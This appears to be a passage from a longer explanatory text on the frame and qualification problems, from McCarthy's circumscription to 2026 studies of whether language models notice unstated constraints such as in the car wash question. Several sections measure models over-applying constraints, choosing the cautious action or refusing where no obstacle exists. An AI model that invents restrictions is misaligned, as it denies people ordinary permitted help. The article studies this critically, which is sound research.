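Only nl2spec and the last step of Monty ask the author. A specific case can also reveal a condition that the author would never have thought to mention. For example, someone who left the lunch break out of a request would probably object at once to a meeting at 12. But a system like Monty proposes 12 only if one of its candidate formulas allows that hour and another rules it out. If every candidate leaves out the lunch break, they all give the same result for 12, so the system doesn't ask about it.

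## McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals: why the conditions cannot all be listed

In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, used the old puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals to give reasons to think that nobody can list every condition a plan can depend on. If someone could list them all for a meeting, a scheduling assistant would never miss a lunch break.

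Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river, where there is a rowboat for two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries. How can all six get across?

Saul Amarel had already put the puzzle into a form a program can search. Three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. One solution is 331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000. A missionary and a cannibal row over, the missionary brings the boat back, two cannibals row over, and so on for 11 crossings. There are only 32 combinations of digits (4 × 4 × 2), so the search is trivial. McCarthy was interested in the earlier step of translating the English text into the digits.

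A literal translation doesn't allow this solution, because at 300 the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on the far bank by three to none. Readers assume that the rule applies only where a missionary is present. Without that assumption, the two groups would always have to be equal in number on each bank, because a surplus of missionaries on one side means a surplus of cannibals on the other. One of each could row over, but neither could bring the boat back alone, so a solver would correctly report `unsat`.

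### The inventive dunce

McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the person replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge". Once bridges are ruled out, the person proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having passengers hang onto the outside of the boat. When McCarthy gives up and reveals the solution, the "inventive dunce" objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

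All of these suggestions are consistent with the text, and each sentence added to the puzzle rules out only one. The conditions also break down into smaller ones. For a rowboat to be usable, its oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can think of more requirements.

The person posing the puzzle could add that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy calls this cheating, since people solve the puzzle without being told these things. He suspects that the only wording without loopholes would amount to describing Amarel's digits in English, so the person making the request would have done the translator's work.

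The dunce who suggests a bridge is annoying because, by convention, nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what the text and common knowledge require. That convention does not apply on a real riverbank, where looking for a bridge would be sensible. The logic problems that researchers give to solvers mostly follow the puzzle convention, so good results on them are weak evidence of good results on real requests, which may leave out something relevant.

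### Three problems that often share a name

Writers use "the frame problem" to mean several difficulties. Three are worth separating because only one has a widely accepted technical solution.

#### What an action leaves unchanged

The frame problem in its original sense, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action does not affect. The puzzle never states that rowing across a river leaves the number of cannibals the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of someone who paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. If the formulas state only that painting changes colour and moving changes position, logic can't establish that the object is still blue, because nothing rules out that moving it changed its colour.

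One can add a formula for each such non-effect, but with 50 actions and 200 properties that means nearly 10,000 formulas. Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution needs only one per property. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, explain it with the property of being broken. The programmer first writes down everything that can change it: dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repair mends things. The programmer then assumes that this list is complete. It follows that an object is broken after an action if and only if

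- the action was dropping it, and it is fragile; or
- the action was exploding a bomb next to it; or
- it was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

Painting a vase is not one of these actions, so it does not change whether the vase is broken, and nobody has to write a separate formula for painting.

The solution depends on the list being complete. If someone sits on the vase and the list omits sitting, the formula implies that the vase is fine. Brachman and Levesque add that actions must have definite outcomes, and that the formulas stay short only if few actions affect each property. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, point out that the solution also assumes actions always succeed. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits this approach with solving the problem of writing the facts down, but not the separate problem of inferring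 efficiently what stays the same. With those limits, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

#### What an action needs in order to work

The boat's need for oars is an example of the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of specifying all the conditions for an action to succeed. In Brachman and Levesque's slides, a robot can repair an object if and only if the object is broken and the robot has glue. But the repair could still fail because the glue has dried out or a piece is missing. In Vo and Foo's example, people who want to start a car check that they have the key but don't check that the tailpipe is clear.

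Different effects of a single action can also have different conditions. Vo and Foo discuss a gunshot at someone wearing a bulletproof jacket. The jacket prevents the death, but the gun still makes a noise and uses up a cartridge. The requirements therefore have to be attached to each effect rather than to shooting as a whole.

Reiter's method can't simply be extended to this problem, because it starts from a complete list. A solution has to let a program expect success without such a list, then give up that expectation when it learns of an obstacle. Several researchers, including Vo and Foo, have proposed ways to do this. Vo and Foo complained in 2005 that most supposed solutions addressed a narrower problem, such as working out extra requirements from constraints the program already has. None of the proposals seems to be as widely accepted as Reiter's treatment of the frame problem.

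#### Which facts matter

Complete information would not solve the problem of relevance. A program that had every fact about an office, including the lunch hour, the date of the next fire drill and the colour of Ann's chair, would still have to identify the lunch hour as relevant to scheduling the meeting.

Which facts matter depends on the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. A programmer could write rules for each situation, but the robot would first have to recognize which situation it is in, and to do that it would need to know which features matter. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to an endless regress.

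Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, argued that no fact can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant. Fast retrieval doesn't solve this problem, because a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins only after someone realizes they are worth searching for. Defenders of classical AI reply that people miss relevant facts too, so a machine needs only a good rule of thumb for when to stop looking. That is a fair standard of success, but it leaves open what that rule should be.

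The problem is much milder where someone has fixed the possible facts beforehand, as in chess or a database with a schema. It has no accepted solution for requests about the world in general.

### Assuming that as little as possible is wrong

Ordinary logic can't express "assume the boat works unless you learn otherwise", because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when we add more. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

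Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) considers a rule that lists its exceptions: birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can't apply the rule until we have proved that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on down the list. Reiter proposes using a default instead, so that if the program fails to prove that Tweety is an exception, it concludes that she flies.

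Circumscription is McCarthy's version of this idea. It takes some property and conjectures that the only things that have it are those that the facts force to have it. If *P* is the property and *A*(*P*) stands for the facts about it, the conjecture is

$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x)),$$

where Φ can be any property we like. In words, if Φ fits the facts as well as *P* does, and everything with Φ also has *P*, then nothing else has *P*.

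For the boat, let *P* be true of anything that is wrong with the boat, and add the rule that the boat can cross if nothing is wrong with it. At first there are no facts about faults, so we can choose a Φ that is true of nothing without contradicting any fact. The formula then implies that nothing is wrong with the boat, so by the rule it can cross.

If someone now reports a leak, Φ has to be true of the leak to fit the facts, so the empty choice no longer works. The smallest choice that works is true only of the leak. The conjecture becomes that the leak is the only thing wrong, and the program can no longer conclude that the boat can cross.

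| Facts about faults | Conjecture | Can we conclude that the boat crosses? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing is wrong | Yes |
| There is a leak | Only the leak is wrong | No |
| Either the oars or the rowlocks are missing | One of the two is missing and nothing else is wrong | No |

(The program applies the crossing rule only after it has made the conjecture about faults. McCarthy separates the steps in the same way in an example about moving blocks.)

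Nobody had to mention leaks, oars or sea monsters in advance. But the language has to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that can exist, which McCarthy admits some philosophers will dislike. The result also depends on which facts the program has. In the earlier parental leave example, a person had to decide whether to add that *only* the staff named in the rule qualify. Circumscribing eligibility would add this automatically, but the addition would be right only if the program had the whole handbook.

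### Choosing what to minimize

A careless use of circumscription would have the program assume that as few objects exist as possible. This rules out the bridge and the helicopter but also the oars, so the dunce can fairly object that the boat is unusable. McCarthy instead minimizes the things that prevent the boat's use. A missing oar is one of them, so the program assumes the boat has its oars. This works because a person who already understood boats chose what to minimize.

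In the paper's closing remarks, McCarthy says that a program needs rules specific to its subject to decide which circumscriptions to make and when to retract them. The result also depends on the vocabulary. If the language had a word for working boats instead of one for faults, assuming as few working boats as possible would leave the travellers stranded. Fodor made a similar point about the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Logic gives no reason to exclude this word from a formal language, even though nobody wants it there.

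A program can reach the wrong answer even with a sensible vocabulary. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a victim. The program assumes that as little as possible changes. In the expected story, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the victim dies. In another, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives. Each story has one change after the loading, so minimizing changes doesn't favour either. In ETAI's *Colloquium Actions and Change*, an online debate between researchers, Hector Geffner finds it odd that the program first concludes that the gun is loaded, but can no longer conclude that it was loaded once the shot is added.

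Researchers found repairs, including one by Andrew Baker in 1989 that changed which parts of the description could vary during the minimization. Vo and Foo conclude that circumscription needs a policy designed for each subject, which is a serious limitation for a translator that must accept requests on any subject.

Ann and Bob's meeting shows another limit. Circumscribing the obstacles in their request gives the reasonable assumption that neither has any other appointment, but also the assumption that nothing prevents a meeting at 12. Circumscription can rule out an unmentioned bridge in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, but it can't add an unmentioned lunch break, so somebody has to tell the program about lunch.

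### What is not recorded is false

Databases use a simpler default, which Reiter (1977) named the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Any statement that cannot be proved from the database is assumed to be false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for a flight between Vancouver and Toulouse, it is assumed that there is no such flight.

One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Ordinary logic can't determine from these records who does not teach B, because a missing entry doesn't imply that the fact is false. The closed-world assumption treats missing entries as false, so the answer is c and d. Only four of the 12 possible pairs are recorded, so the assumption saves writing down eight negative facts, and it saves more in a large database.

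A staff database suits this assumption well. The company decides who its employees are and must record them all to pay them, so a person who is not in the table almost certainly doesn't work there. Counting the staff also requires assuming that the people in the database are all the people there are and that different names belong to different people. Reiter (1981) sets out both of these assumptions in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*.

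The same table can be incomplete in other respects. An empty cell in an allergies column, for example, may mean that nobody asked. Reiter warns that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain", which is why LUNAR could wrongly treat an untested moon rock as containing no silicon. The assumption can also produce contradictions. If a database records only that Ann is in Paris or Rome, neither can be proved from it, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database made up of plain facts and rules that each have at most one positive conclusion, a condition that ordinary tables meet.

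A request leaves out most of the world, and it may omit something either because it is absent or because it is too obvious to mention. The puzzle mentions neither the bridge nor the oars, so the closed-world assumption rules out both. In Ann and Bob's request, it would rule out the unmentioned appointments, which is probably right, but it would also rule out the lunch break.

### Managing without a list

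Some critics object to McCarthy's reliance on logic itself. Marvin Minsky thought that logic doesn't suit common-sense knowledge, even with defaults added, and McCarthy responded in a 1982 draft, *A Bird Can Fly*. Dreyfus and the philosopher Michael Wheeler went further and argued that people don't usually cope with the world by drawing inferences from stored sentences. Someone who rows every day has no list of requirements to check, but will notice at once if an oar is missing. If relevance comes from this kind of familiarity, the problem of choosing among millions of stored facts doesn't arise in the same form.

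Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s and 1990s were an early attempt to build machines on this principle. They reacted directly to their surroundings without a detailed internal description, but Dreyfus said they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they responded only to fixed features of those surroundings.

A language model is a more promising candidate because it learns from an enormous amount of text, so nobody has to list what boats need. It also weakens one of McCarthy's arguments. When others suggested treating the bridge as improbable, he replied that people settle on the normal picture before they consider bridges or sea monsters, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. A language model assigns probabilities to continuations of a text without anyone listing the possibilities first. But people rarely write down what is obvious, so its training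 text may seldom mention the conditions that requests leave out. And some philosophers argue that the problem of relevance arises for neural networks too.

Evidence that a trained model can manage without a list should include success in unfamiliar situations, since the model has probably read the missionaries puzzle many times. The model should also change its plan when one relevant fact changes, such as whether there is a bridge a mile upstream, and keep the plan when only the boat's colour changes. It would have to do this without a hint that something is missing, because in the tests of flawed database questions, a mild warning roughly doubled the share of flaws that models noticed. It also shouldn't succeed only by asking about far-fetched possibilities such as sea monsters.

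The evidence so far is mixed. Models can fill gaps without a list of conditions, but in the contract tests this often led Claude to judge statements supported when the text didn't guarantee them. Researchers have since tested models more directly on everyday requests with one unstated condition, beginning with a question about a car wash.

Even a model that passed all these tests could still translate requests poorly. A person can avoid booking meetings at lunchtime for years without putting the rule into words, and a model's habits may be just as hard to state. That may not matter if the model answers the request itself, but a solver receives only the constraints that the model writes down.

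## The car wash question: constraints that everyday requests leave unstated

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that a car needed washing and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that commenters there brought up the frame problem, meaning, loosely, the problem of knowing which unstated facts matter.

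In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question and had it choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Eleven chose correctly on the first try. Over ten more runs per model, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten runs and wrote about fuel efficiency when it was wrong.

Some correct answers had nothing to do with where the car was. The model Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs it made the same argument and recommended walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was one of the five perfect scorers, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. It is unlikely that the smaller model understands errands better.

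Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose the correct answer, "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs.

### Is the question badly put?

Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". Others thought a chatbot should ask why the user is going to the car wash, but Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly".

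A clarifying question would also achieve little here. The request doesn't say where the car is, but the only sensible reading is that it's at home and has to be driven to the car wash. If it were already there, its owner would have nothing to drive, unless they had a second car, which nobody mentioned. The request therefore has one answer, which depends on a constraint the speaker took for granted, so it isn't underspecified in the sense used earlier.

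Models also take that constraint into account once someone points it out. Whenever Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "walk", Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. That is a leading question, but in the simplest version of the test the model corrected its answer in 19 of 20 cases.

In a solver's language, the request could look like this:

```
(declare-const drive Bool)        ; true: drive, false: walk
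(declare-const car_there Bool)    ; the car is at the car wash
(declare-const washed Bool)
(assert washed)                   ; stated: the goal
(assert (=> washed car_there))    ; unstated: washing needs the car
(assert (=> car_there drive))     ; unstated: the car is at home
```

Driving is the only solution that satisfies all three assertions. If the translator omits either of the unstated ones, walking also becomes a solution, and the solver will return it if given any preference for saving fuel.

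### Right answers that are only caution

A model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may just favour driving whenever someone asks this kind of question. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a second question without the constraint to distinguish between these explanations. If the user is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, so a model that tracks the constraint should answer "walk".

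| Going to wash the car | Going to buy a gift card | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer depends on the constraint |
| Drive | Drive | The model favours driving either way |
| Walk | Walk | The model misses the constraint |
| Walk | Drive | The model has it backwards |

An ordinary test asks only the first question, so it gives full marks to both of the first two rows.

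Li and colleagues turn this into a number called selectivity. Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the cautious action (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses the same action when someone has removed the constraint. Then

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always tracks the constraint scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" also scores 0.

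For example, on the test described below, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 91.6% of the time when the constraint applied and 30.6% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610. Its accuracy on an ordinary test would be 91.6%. If both versions count equally, its accuracy is (91.6 + 69.4) / 2 = 80.5%.

In the terms used for translations, missing a constraint is an omission, and applying one that doesn't exist is an invention. An ordinary test of this kind detects only omissions.

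### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. They measured the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by that of "drive", so a positive score favours walking. For comparison, they asked the same question about going to a coffee shop.

If a model treats the car's presence as a strict requirement, distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, so the score should stay below zero and hardly change. In all seven models the score fell as the distance grew, and in six of them it started above zero. The table shows four of the seven.

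| Model | Car wash: score at 10 m | Car wash: first prefers driving at | Coffee: score at 10 m | Coffee: first prefers driving at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | 200 m | +13.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | 2 km | +8.4 | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | 3 km | +4.6 | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 10 m | +0.9 | 500 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive" for the car wash. The need to bring the car lowered the score for walking from 8.4 to 4.9, but the answer didn't change until the distance reached 2 kilometres. Li and colleagues describe this effect as a shift. The preference for walking weakens with distance with or without the constraint, and the constraint lowers it by a roughly constant amount at every distance.

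GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. It only slightly preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough. Li and colleagues argue that it gets the right answer without treating the constraint as a requirement. That seems a little harsh, since a model can be less sure in some cases and still be right in all of them. In a similar test with prices, the shift was large enough that five of six models chose correctly at every price.

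The method also measures snap judgments, because the researchers added "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities, leaving the models no chance to reason in writing. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking 100 kilometres for a coffee, an answer that would presumably change if the model could reason first. GPT-OSS-120B, which did best on this test, answered "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs.

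### A hundred matched pairs

To see how common the failure is, Li and colleagues first wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. It sorts hidden constraints into five families:

- **Presence:** something has to be at the destination, as at the car wash.
- **Capability:** the chosen means can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot.
- **Validity:** a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tire.
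- **Scope:** the place doesn't offer the service, such as tire repair at an ordinary gas station.
- **Procedure:** a step or a time window gets in the way, such as a closed store.

Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 82% and 93% on the other families. But HOB can't measure selectivity well, because its paired versions often differ in more than the constraint. On average, one version is ten words longer than the other.

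The second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ much less than those in the first benchmark. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can easily carry. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action and that action changed when the constraint was removed. They finalized each batch of scenarios before running any model on it.

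The original car wash question was apparently left out of the set. HOB's number for that scenario is on the list of 15 that failed validation even after a rewrite. This doesn't show that the question itself is badly worded, since the fault may have been in one of the altered versions.

In July 2026, Li and colleagues gave ten models each prompt seven times, and the models had to choose between two labelled actions. The last column shows how often each model chose the cautious action in the 16 presence scenarios when the constraint applied.

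| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | $p_A$, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
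| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first on an ordinary test. But in 19 scenarios it mostly chose the cautious action in both versions, and it ranks fourth by selectivity.

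The models still missed presence constraints fairly often. Averaged over all ten models, $p_A$ was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other family. In a scenario about going across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Inventions, by contrast, occurred in all five families, at rates of 19 to 28%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score higher than the human raters, at 0.876 to their 0.867. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since the model's 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The intervals for the next three models also include the human figure. That figure is inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. A new group of people would probably disagree with the answers more often, so the best models may compare better with people than the table suggests.

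### Listing the conditions first

The obvious remedy is to have the model write down what the goal requires before it answers, which is close to what a translation layer does. Writing "the car must be at the car wash" makes the unstated constraint explicit and should make the choice easy.

Li and colleagues tested this on four models by adding to the CORE-100 prompts an instruction to list the conditions necessary for accomplishing the stated goal before answering. The table shows how each score changed.

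| Model | Change in $p_A$ | Change in $p_R$ | Change in selectivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.000 | −0.027 | +0.027 | −0.040 to +0.097 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.026 | +0.036 | −0.010 | −0.051 to +0.033 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.031 | −0.013 | −0.019 | −0.068 to +0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 | −0.087 to −0.007 |

None of the four models clearly improved. Claude's small gain could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 caught a few more constraints but also invented a few more, so the net effect was about zero. GPT-5.4 seems to have become worse, though the decline is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

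For three of the models, $p_A$ was already above 0.9, which left little room to reduce omissions. GPT-5.4 had more room on presence constraints, where it was right less than half the time. These scenarios account for essentially all its omissions, about 59 of its 700 answers. Instructing it to list what the goal required produced a net gain of about three answers, so it nearly always missed the same constraints as before.

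The scores record only the final choice, so they don't show whether the model left the crucial condition off its list or listed it and then ignored it. The difference matters for a translation layer. Handing the list to a solver would fix the second problem but not the first, because a solver can't use a condition that isn't on the list.

The answer format may also have weakened the test. In CORE-100, the choice goes on the first line of the response. If that format still applied when the researchers added their instruction, a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand would have had to choose before writing any list.

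#### A different result on the looser benchmark

The same instruction looked more successful on HOB, where models answered freely and another language model graded the answers. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. GPT-5.4 improved both where a constraint applied (71.8% to 82.4%) and where it didn't (58.9% to 70.9%). General caution can't explain both gains, because it would have helped on one kind of prompt and hurt on the other.

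Llama 4 Scout's overall score also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because the model did much better when the constraint was absent (28.4% to 58.2%). When the constraint applied, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer formats and scoring, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these. CORE-100 is the better measure of selectivity because its pairs are so close and ordinary software reads the answers. Its results give good reason to doubt that a single added sentence will fix the problem, but they are weaker evidence about a system that actually finishes the list before anything else happens.

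#### Other instructions, and stating the condition outright

Three other instructions did no better on CORE-100. Telling models to think step by step changed almost nothing. Telling them to break the goal into steps or resources gave DeepSeek R1 a small but reliable gain of 0.041, but did not reliably help the other three models. The third instruction was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. This raised DeepSeek R1's rate of invented constraints by 31 percentage points, apparently because the model went on answering as if the resource were missing.

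Stating the condition directly works much better. In another version of each scenario, Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", which gives the prerequisite but not the answer. With this clause, all ten models scored at least 95%. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of about the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference.

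So models usually act on the right condition once it is in the text, and producing it is harder. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate writing the conditions from reasoning with them. But the researchers added the condition only where it applied. A translation layer has to determine when to add it, and when to leave it out because the user is only buying a gift card at the car wash.

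### Structure in a short prompt and a long one

Jo's two studies of the car wash question initially give a more hopeful picture of structured prompts. They use STAR, a structure taken from job interview advice. The model has to write down the situation, task, action and result before answering. Jo first tested STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a car wash 100 metres away, and then on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026).

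| Model | Instructions | "Drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The role, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The role, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The role, plus STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The role, plus STAR, in a 10-line prompt | 20 of 20 |
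| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR within a 60-line prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR within a 60-line prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

In all 17 successful STAR runs, the line where the model described the task was mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about the person. This line works like a small specification, and the answer followed from how the model wrote it.

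The facts helped much less. They included the car's location in the driveway, which corresponds to the last line of the solver code above. They left out the line before it, which requires the car to be at the car wash to be washed. A translation layer that looks up facts about the user would have the same gap. Li and colleagues' added clauses worked better, probably because they stated the prerequisite.

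#### Where the answer comes first

The 60-line prompt comes from InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. It contains the same STAR instructions, along with many others about style and length. Jo attributes the failure to directions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model more likely to state its conclusion first. In a separate trial, the response began with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

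This explanation is plausible, and it fits the worry about CORE-100's answer format, since a list of conditions can't influence a choice the model has already written down. But the two prompts differ in much more than the order of the answer. The long one has the model play a job candidate, for instance, and Jo did not test removing only the answer-first directions. Jo also didn't run Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so its perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to the structure.

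Neither study included a question without the constraint, so instructions that led the model to say "drive" every time would also have scored 100%. On CORE-100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already chose the cautious action in 23% of the cases where the constraint was absent, and STAR might have raised or lowered that figure. Jo's results are good evidence that the order of writing matters, but they do little to show that structure makes a model more selective.

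### Does the model know the constraint?

Jo obtained corrections with one follow-up question, which suggests that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for evidence of this inside two open models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. The data come from May 2026, before the validated version of CORE-100 existed, and the scenarios come from HOB.

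The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to classify prompts by whether they contained the hidden constraint, using only the numbers that a model computes as it reads each prompt. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

They then tested whether these numbers affect the answer. They ran the model on a prompt that stated the constraint, then copied its internal state at the last word into a run where the constraint was unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the right answer went from about 4 times as probable as the wrong one to about 2,400 times. The same swap changed the answers only slightly on prompts without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect on either kind of prompt.

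The paper concludes that such failures occur because models don't use knowledge they have. The evidence is weaker than its title suggests, since the swap worked in only one of the two models. The probe may also have picked up on differences in wording, because few of HOB's pairs are close matches. If prompts without a constraint tend to describe different errands, a probe can separate them from prompts with one without detecting anything like "the car has to be there". Repeating the experiment with the validated pairs would be a better test.

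#### Checking the grading

The same paper reports that prompting made models far less accurate on questions where the constraint was absent. An instruction to list preconditions, for example, lowered DeepSeek R1's accuracy on those questions by about 53 percentage points. Letting models think at length before answering seemed just as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 got no more than 4% of the questions right.

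These results are hard to reconcile with the later ones. On the validated pairs, an instruction to list conditions raised DeepSeek R1's error rate on such questions by less than 4 points. The difference is likely due to grading, because a language model (Qwen3-32B) judged every answer in the earlier study.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers using a description of the hidden constraint, even for questions where the constraint no longer applied. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the software's reading of all 480 answers.

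This doesn't prove that the earlier grades are wrong. The judge was a different model, and HOB's notes were supposed to say when a constraint had been removed. It isn't clear which notes the judge had in the experiments on prompting and thinking. But such a mistake would produce exactly this kind of collapse, from 60% to 4%. One of the paper's tables also lists an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible. The probe and the swapped states don't depend on the judge, so they are not affected. The claims about prompting and longer thinking shouldn't be relied on until someone regrades those answers.

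The judge enforced a constraint from its list that didn't apply in this case, much as a solver would.

### Newer models

Recent models get the original question right. In polls on Opper's website, where models answer and debate users' questions, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both answered "drive", as did Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in another poll. Their explanations are also correct and mention that the car has to be at the car wash.

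But the question is now famous. Claude Fable 5 described it as "a classic trick question". Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, thinks it no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet. A correct answer could come from better reasoning or from training data that discusses the question.

Models still often failed on less familiar questions in mid-2026. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added to each prices, times and distances that encourage calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of cases. When a tool lacked a necessary property, Claude did so in 30.3% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 52.8%.

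On 44.0% of the requests, the model GLM-5.1 recognized early that something was wrong but still produced a plan. Wu and colleagues took answers of this kind from several models and asked about the underlying fact on its own. The models got it right more than 90% of the time.

These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had fooled strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Simple instructions to check whether a task is feasible raised the scores substantially. But every request in the set is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The improvement may therefore be partly due to greater caution in general, as in the tests of flawed database questions, where a stronger warning also made models reject sound questions.

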